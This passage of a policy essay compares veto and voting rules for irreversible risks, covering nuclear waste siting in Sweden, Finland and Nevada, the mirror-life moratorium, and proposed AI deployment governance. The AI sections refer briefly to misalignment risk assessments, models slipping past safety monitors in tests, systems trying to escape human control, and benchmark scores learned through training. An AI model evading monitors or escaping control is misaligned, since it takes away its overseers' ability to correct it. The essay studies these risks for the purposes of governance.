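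SKB turned to municipalities that already had nuclear plants. Varberg refused. Östhammar accepted a study within four weeks, while Oskarshamn negotiated for seventeen months before accepting, because it wanted to know exactly when it could still say no. Swedish municipalities can veto such projects, but for nuclear waste the government may override them in the national interest, a power known as the veto valve. It may not use the valve if another municipality might be willing or a better site might exist. SKB had argued that much of Sweden's rock was suitable, so it would have struggled to rule out either possibility. In 1997 the environment minister also assured the municipalities that the government did not consider it acceptable to use the valve.

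This assurance probably made it easier to agree to a study. In Strulovici's voting model, people refuse a trial because they fear others will make it permanent. Storuman and Malå had shown that a municipality could take part and then leave, so agreeing to a study committed it to very little, unlike the vote for Brexit. Municipalities could also claim up to 2 million kronor a year from a national fund to check SKB's work themselves.

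Östhammar's council made its final decision on 13 October 2020, approving a repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark by 38 votes to 7, with 3 abstentions, according to Östhammar Municipality's *Östhammars kommun säger ja till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle i Forsmark*. In a poll earlier that year, 82% of respondents had supported the repository, according to the British government's *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

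The main scientific dispute was over the copper canisters that would hold the fuel. Researchers in Stockholm had argued for years that copper could corrode faster underground than SKB assumed, and in 2018 an environmental court advised the government to require more evidence. Some councillors wanted to wait until the authorities had examined the latest corrosion experiment. The deputy mayor answered that there would always be new results and that the council relied on the national regulator, which did not expect the experiment to change its judgement. That reply is fair only if the regulator could still stop the project, which it could. The national government approved the repository in January 2022.

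### Nevada's objection

The United States gave the affected state a weaker kind of veto. In 1987, Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site. The governor could object to the president's choice, and the objection would stand unless both houses overrode it by simple majority within a fixed time. Waiting was therefore the default, but it was weakly protected. ILSR, an advocacy institute, pointed out that Nevada had no reactors, while the 31 states with waste to get rid of held 62 of the 100 Senate votes.

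Officials disagreed sharply about the site. The energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, called it "scientifically sound and suitable" after $6.8 billion of studies (PBS, 2002). Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, called the project the product of "extremely bad science" (quoted in AIP, 2002). Less partisan reviewers also had doubts. According to LCV's *Yucca Mountain*, a campaign group's page, congressional auditors listed 293 unresolved technical issues, and a federal review board rated the technical basis for the performance estimates "weak to moderate".

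Guinn objected on 8 April 2002. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-200* (2002) shows that the House passed the override resolution on 8 May and the Senate on 9 July, and that the president signed it on 23 July. The House vote was 306 to 117, and the Senate passed the resolution by voice vote. Many accounts give the Senate's vote as 60 to 39, which Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00167* lists as the earlier vote to take up the resolution.

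Congress overrode Nevada's veto, but the repository has still not been built. The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration halted the project, citing the state's opposition, and Congress has provided no new money for it since the 2010 budget. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator, was Senate majority leader. Overriding the veto had taken one vote in each house, but building the repository needed new funding every year, which gave opponents repeated chances to block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that regulatory staff later judged that the site would meet all the applicable standards, though the project lacked land and water rights. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorises, and the country has about 99,000 tonnes of spent fuel, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it.

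| Community | Its answer | Who could override it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | 71% against (1995) | Government, in limited cases | SKB went elsewhere |
| Malå, Sweden | 54% against (1997) | Government, in limited cases | SKB went elsewhere |
| Eurajoki, Finland | 20–7 for (2000) | Nobody | Construction licence in 2015 |
| Nevada, United States | Governor objected (2002) | Simple majorities in Congress | Override, but no repository |
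| Östhammar, Sweden | 38–7 for (2020) | Government, in limited cases | Government approval in 2022 |

Strong vetoes led to consent less by making people willing than by obliging the developer to look for communities that already were. Eurajoki and Östhammar, which consented, already lived with reactors. Storuman and Malå had the same veto as Östhammar but no reactors, and they refused. Nevada had no reactors either, so its weak veto may not fully explain the deadlock there.

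Recent events in North America fit this explanation. In 2024, two Ontario communities voted to go forward as possible hosts, and Canada's nuclear waste organisation chose one of them, Ignace. In January 2026, the US government invited states to volunteer for nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal. The Congressional Research Service counts 26 applications and five finalists. The developers of two federally licensed private storage sites in Texas and New Mexico reportedly do not plan to go ahead against the states' wishes.

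Asking for volunteers identifies municipalities willing to host a site, but doesn't show that their rock is safe. If each of 286 municipalities had an independent 1% chance of mistakenly accepting an unsafe site, the chance that at least one would accept is 94%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and Swedish reviewers had a similar worry when they accused SKB of moving too quickly from seeking the best site to accepting any site. The Nordic procedures guard against it by requiring separate approvals from the community and a safety regulator. Östhammar's council gave its consent but deferred to the regulator on the facts about copper, so its vote was not independent evidence that the canisters would last.

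The local veto also depends on conditions that a global risk lacks. Malå's refusal only sent the waste elsewhere, and the developer could offer willing hosts jobs and buildings in return for the risk. Neighbouring towns and people born in later millennia had no veto. The moral case for a veto may be stronger when the risk is to the whole world, but the experience of Sweden and Finland is a less useful guide to how one would work.

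### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If it could feed itself in the wild, it might spread without limit, and nobody could remove it. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

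Some signatories of the appeal against making mirror bacteria had been trying to build mirror cells. The group gave no single probability of catastrophe, but argued that the possible harm was extreme and that nobody could rule it out. The default favours caution because nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium, which the group thought was at least a decade away. Funders and journals can discourage attempts, but the appeal is not binding.

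In 2025 the debate shifted from whether to stop work toward mirror organisms to where to stop it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating the organisms, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which earlier steps to restrict. Building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, would be one of the last major steps before a mirror cell, but it could also help produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, objected to broad limits on such research. At the end of 2025 no mirror cell existed, and restraint remained largely voluntary.

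As at Asilomar, the people best able to do the work asked their own field to stop, but this time they asked years before anyone could build a mirror cell. The request was easy to accept because nobody had to abandon a finished product. Widespread agreement in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how laboratories will behave once they can build one, when any laboratory that thought the danger exaggerated could act alone.

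## Decision rules in use and proposed for AI deployment

Several companies can already take the next step in building advanced AI, and in the United States they generally don't need anyone else's approval. Mirror-life laboratories may be in the same position in ten years. Each AI company writes and applies its own safety framework, a policy on which dangers to check for and how to respond.

Others have suggested different ways to decide. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic,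 outlined a law that would let the government block dangerous models. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how everyone affected by an AI system could help decide whether to authorise it.

As voting rules, these arrangements have little in common:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whose risk beliefs count | Whose values count | Threshold | Default | Who can block |
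|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Each developer | The developer's | The developer's | Whatever the developer sets | Launch | The developer, or a government using existing powers |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientists' | The public's | Broad consensus and strong public support | Wait | A large minority of scientists, or an unwilling public |
| Amodei's proposals | A government agency | The agency's and outside testers' | Officials', on the public's behalf | "Unacceptable risk", not yet defined | Launch after testing | The agency |
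| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and the president | Legislators' | Legislators' | An ordinary law | Launch until the Act passes, then wait | Congress, by passing the Act |
| Authorisation by stakeholders | Everyone affected, or their representatives | Stakeholders' | Stakeholders' | Limits that stakeholders choose, for example by taking the median | Wait until the system meets the limits | A majority, by choosing strict limits |

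### Developers judging their own risks

Suppose voter A from the running example runs the only company that can launch. A puts the risk at 0.1%, well below the shared break-even probability of 1%, and launches. The other four voters' beliefs don't affect the decision. If E ran the company, it would wait.

A company may also gain more from success than the public does. If success is worth 10 to the company and failure is still a loss of 99, the company breaks even at a failure probability of about 9%, so even D, who puts the risk at 5%, would launch.

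Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is one example. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report rates this risk with a word instead of a probability. The rating rose from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A voter who would support a launch only if the probability of catastrophe were below 1% can't use this rating to decide, because "low" could mean 0.1% or 5%.

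Anthropic also sets the standard it must meet. The August report lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. That is reasonable when nobody knows what the dangers will look like, but it means outsiders can't rely on the old threshold still applying when it is needed.

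METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has provided the main outside check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. That reason will stop applying as models improve. The reviewers put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

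The reviewers were also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk, so a favourable review is weak evidence. If reviewers would approve 95% of safe launches and 70% of disastrous ones, their approval would lower D's estimate from 5% to only 3.7%, and D would still want to wait.

For that review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for two assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration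 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but it means readers can see only some of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

METR advises Anthropic but has no vote. In October and November, it reviewed models that Anthropic already had in mid-July, so a warning would have come about three months late, and Anthropic could have ignored it.

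### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Now suppose that each of the five voters runs a company that can launch alone. One willing company is enough, so if they all share the same values, a launch happens whenever

lowest risk belief < break-even probability.

The lowest belief is 0.1%, so there is a launch. C, D and E could all raise their estimates to 99% without changing the result. If A and B left the industry, C would launch at 0.5%. Adding a cautious company never makes the industry as a whole more cautious, whereas adding an optimistic one can make it bolder. (This is the unilateralist's curse with companies as the actors. When their values differ, the decisive company may instead be the one with the most to gain.)

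A, the most optimistic developer, also changes what the others should do. E, the most pessimistic, puts the risk at 20%, so A's launch is worth −19 to E. Suppose E believes that, with more care, E's own company could launch at a risk of 15%, which would be worth 0.85 − 14.85 = −14. If A is certain to launch otherwise, and E can prevent this by going first, E should launch, even though the risk is fifteen times the 1% at which E would break even.

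The chance of catastrophe depends on whether E's launch replaces A's or adds to it. If both launch and the two risks are independent, E should estimate the chance at 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, which is higher than for either launch alone.

Part of Amodei's case for building AI at Anthropic is that a careful company at the front of the industry can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The argument holds only if the benefit of spreading safety practices outweighs the harm of speeding up the field, which is hard to measure from inside or outside the company.

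Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Giving up that much time makes the delay a credible sign of concern. But it does not restrain the most optimistic developer, and Amodei acknowledges that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

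### Requiring both scientists and the public to agree

The Statement on Superintelligence would reverse the default by barring anyone from developing superintelligence without "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. More than 133,000 people have signed the statement (Rost, 2026, *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*).

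If the five voters are the scientists, three put the risk below 1% and two put it above. Three of five is not a broad consensus, so the group waits, even though A alone would have launched. The clean test result described earlier would lower D's estimate to 0.6%. Four of the five would then support a launch, but E, whose estimate would be 2.7%, would still object.

Whether four out of five is enough depends on what "broad" means. The statement doesn't specify a number, define who counts as a scientist, or name a body to judge when the conditions have been met. These gaps help explain how such a varied group could sign it, but a government would have to fill them before using the statement as a rule.

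The two conditions roughly follow the division in which experts judge facts and citizens judge values, though that division is no clearer here than elsewhere. Both groups must approve a launch.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, says it only requires adequate safety measures and is not a ban, or even a moratorium, in the usual sense. He is right if developers could eventually satisfy scientists and the public, but the requirement would be a permanent ban if no evidence could ever satisfy them.

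### Giving governments the power to block

Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He also objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their models. This is a fair criticism of asking each voter for a single estimate of the risk. Voter A's 0.1% and voter E's 20% may partly reflect different assumptions about how careful the company will be. A voter who puts the risk at 0.5% with good safeguards and 10% without them might reasonably vote to launch only if the safeguards are in place.

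His proposals would turn some of those conditions into law. Stanton reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training or internally using a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

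Amodei would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. A developer might have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

An agency with the power to block a launch has to act to stop it, while a launch that needs a licence can't go ahead until the agency approves it. An agency that is short of staff or can't make up its mind therefore lets a launch through under the first system and holds it up under the second. Suppose the five voters sit on the agency's board. If blocking takes a majority, D and E can't stop the launch with their two votes. If blocking takes four votes, the launch can go ahead with three of the five members against it. But if a licence takes four votes, D and E can stop the launch.

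Calvin made a similar complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress before Amodei published his proposals. He thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model, while overriding much of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas, which would leave more bodies able to object.

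In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as undefined. The order shows that officials can already act quickly against a model in use, but it is a poor example of a decision rule because outsiders couldn't tell what risk the officials had in mind or how large they thought it was. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive decisions of this kind.

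A bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). A critic can object, as the title suggests, that the list covers existing systems. Any such list will either include some harmless systems or miss some dangerous ones, because legislators have to write it before anyone has seen a superintelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

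The Act would make one decision for every developer, so the most optimistic company would no longer decide whether to launch. Until it becomes law, companies may launch by default. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. Supporters of caution would then need a two-thirds supermajority in each house to override the veto. If the Act did pass, its opponents would face the same obstacles in repealing it.

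### Voting on safety limits

Bachmann and colleagues treat authorisation as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which can include the whole public. Stakeholders could vote yes or no before development begins, but Bachmann and colleagues focus on a more flexible procedure, in which stakeholders first choose what to measure and then set binding limits that the finished system must meet.

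For the limits, they suggest procedures based on the median, to reduce the influence of outliers and strategic voting. Suppose the five voters must decide how often a model may slip past its safety monitor in tests:

| Voter | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| A | 5% |
| B | 5% |
| C | 2% |
| D | 0.5% |
| E | 0% |

The median is 2%, and the average is 2.5%. If A dishonestly says 100%, the average rises to 21.5%, but the median stays at 2%. A gains nothing by exaggerating, because A's answer is already above the median. If A gave an answer below 2%, the median could only fall, which A doesn't want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to D and E, as long as each voter prefers a limit closer to their own.

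Using the median answer again amounts to simple majority rule. A group that wanted a four-fifths majority could use the second-strictest answer, 0.5%, and keep much of the protection against exaggeration. The median makes the vote harder to manipulate, but the group still has to decide how much protection a minority deserves.

It also matters whether the limits apply to the probability of catastrophe or to test results. If the voters set a limit on the probability, all five would choose 1% but disagree about whether the launch met it. The launch would meet the limit if judged by their median belief (0.5%) but not by their average belief (5.14%). A limit on test results avoids this dispute only if the tests reveal the danger people are worried about. Bachmann and colleagues accept that stakeholders may need a further collective decision on whether a system has met its limits.

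They know of no established method for choosing both the measures and the limits with guarantees of fairness. They also want a separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose model, which would require many votes, and they expect most people to need deliberation or expert representatives. They aim to analyse such procedures and do not propose an institution to run one. The approach looks workable for a specific use, such as screening job applications, but is less suited to a model that could cause a catastrophe whatever its customers use it for.

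### If consensus never comes

All the stricter rules depend on evidence that may not exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, an AI risk researcher, writes that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and a good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks.

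Supporters of a prohibition see the lack of consensus as a reason to wait, because they think it accurately reflects the state of knowledge. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, compares AI with the Trinity test in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The physicists had found the risk of catastrophe negligible, whereas the AI scientists raising the alarm say they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people.

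That seems a good answer for now, but it can't justify waiting forever. If no result could persuade the sceptics, developers have no reason to run expensive tests for them. Scientists could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what evidence would change their minds. Anyone who couldn't name such evidence would in effect be voting for a permanent ban, and the group could then debate that openly.

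### The cost of delay

Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths if AI would save lives. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still calls for slower progress.

A rough calculation shows how both can be reasonable. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. If a successful launch would halve that number, each year of waiting costs 30 million lives, or 0.375% of the population. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. The longest delay that each voter should accept to remove the risk completely is:

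| Voter | Risk belief | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1% | 3 months |
| C | 0.5% | 16 months |
| D | 5% | 13 years |
| E | 20% | 53 years |

The harm from delay is a serious objection to an indefinite wait, but not to a short one. A 90-day wait would be barely acceptable even to A, and only if it removed the whole risk. The calculation gives the life of someone with one year left the same weight as the life of someone with eighty, and it leaves out future generations. Correcting either would usually lengthen the acceptable delay. The acceptable delay would be shorter if the group learned little by waiting, since delay alone doesn't make a launch safer.

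### Rivals abroad

A national law doesn't restrain developers in other countries, so the most optimistic developer in the world may still determine whether a launch happens. Suppose E's country waits, and there is a 50% chance that a rival country launches at what E considers a 20% risk. Waiting is then worth −9.5 to E. Launching first would be better only if it prevented the rival's launch and carried a risk below 10.5%, about half the rival's. The existence of a rival therefore justifies a launch only if E believes the domestic one would be much safer.

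Amodei would try to widen that safety gap and gain time by restricting chip exports to China, blocking Chinese remote access to data centres and protecting American models from theft. Browne would start with a British ban and build a coalition of states around it. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. That is true of a state that shares his estimate of the risk, but a government that puts the risk at 0.1% may see a great deal to gain by going first.

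Neither the United States nor China can currently block an AI launch in the other country. In September 2026 they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue about AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). A hotline lets one government warn the other after something goes wrong, which is too late if the step that caused it is irreversible.

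The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. It says this creates option value. If verification worked, each government could promise to wait as long as the other did, giving each a veto. Without verification, each has to guess what the other is doing, and the more pessimistic one may launch first for the same reason that E did.

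### Public refusal and the fear of losing out

Critics may also say that the public is too poorly informed to have a veto, and polls do show that people's answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. Under the statement, though, public support can't make up for scientific doubt, so a poorly informed public could block a safe launch but could not approve a dangerous one alone. Blocking a safe launch is the less harmful mistake, and it could be made less common by a review like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents studied recombinant DNA for months before consenting.

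People may also refuse for reasons other than misunderstanding the danger. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, models a typical household that can veto AI development by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. If development continues, there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger. The leap has a 70% chance of more than doubling the household's consumption. Otherwise, the owners of AI companies take most of the gains, and the household's consumption falls by a quarter.

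The household vetoes AI development, although the good outcome is more than twice as likely as the bad one and the economy grows in both. It can't insure itself by buying shares in AI companies, because many are privately owned or don't exist yet. If it could, its consumption would rise by half in either outcome, and it would allow development.

This argument covers lost income and doesn't extend to extinction. Chen, who had AI agents write most of the paper, warns in a preface that the general result is wrong unless extinction risk is left out. The model gives extinction a utility of zero and being alive a utility that is always negative, so the household would rather be extinct. The numerical example still holds without extinction, but it assumes a coefficient of risk aversion of 10. At 4, the value Chen uses to explain stock prices, the same household would welcome AI. The model shows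 that a veto can be rational, but it gives little reason to think that most people would want one.

It does suggest a way to win some of them over. In another of Chen's examples, the economy grows tenfold and the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners, paid to the household, would raise its consumption to 3.5 times the original level, even with 27% of the money lost to waste. A government that promised such payments in advance would make a launch worth more to people who fear for their livelihoods, and so raise their break-even probability. The promise would not persuade E, who fears that everyone will die. Because such payments can win public support without making a launch safer, public support can't replace the scientific condition.

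### Which releases need a strict rule

Ordinary testing and liability suit most AI releases better than a vote of the world's scientists. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually withdraw it, as Anthropic had to for foreign users in June. If a new version gives bad medical advice, the company can restore the old one and compensate the people it harmed.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back once other people have copied them. The same is true of stolen weights. Internal use is harder to classify. A company can switch off a model that helps with its research, but that won't undo any flaws the model has already passed on to its successors. A company could also lose control of a model before releasing it, which is a good reason for Amodei to include training and internal use in his proposals. Anthropic's August report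 covers internal use too, and treats reversible and irreversible threats from it separately.

A release needs more than an off switch to be reversible. Rost, writing about AI systems with governing powers, argues that an identifiable human institution must have the authority to shut the system down and be able to do so without needing greater abilities than it has. Someone also has to notice the problem in time. A hospital or power grid that has come to depend on a model may be unable to stop using it at short notice, so a release that was reversible at first may not stay reversible. A series of small releases can therefore add up to an irreversible step without anyone having voted on that step.

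The five voters may also disagree about whether a launch can be reversed. Suppose a strict review would stop a dangerous launch but cause a delay with a loss of 0.1. E expects to lose 19 from an irreversible launch, so E should want a review if the chance that the release can't be undone is at least 0.5%. D, who expects to lose 4, should want one at 2.5%. A expects to gain from the launch either way and would never ask for a review. If developers decide which of their own releases are irreversible, the most optimistic one can avoid the strict rule by calling its release reversible. An outside body therefore has to decide, and it should be willing to order a review when only a minority is concerned, because an unnecessary review does far less harm than skipping a necessary one.
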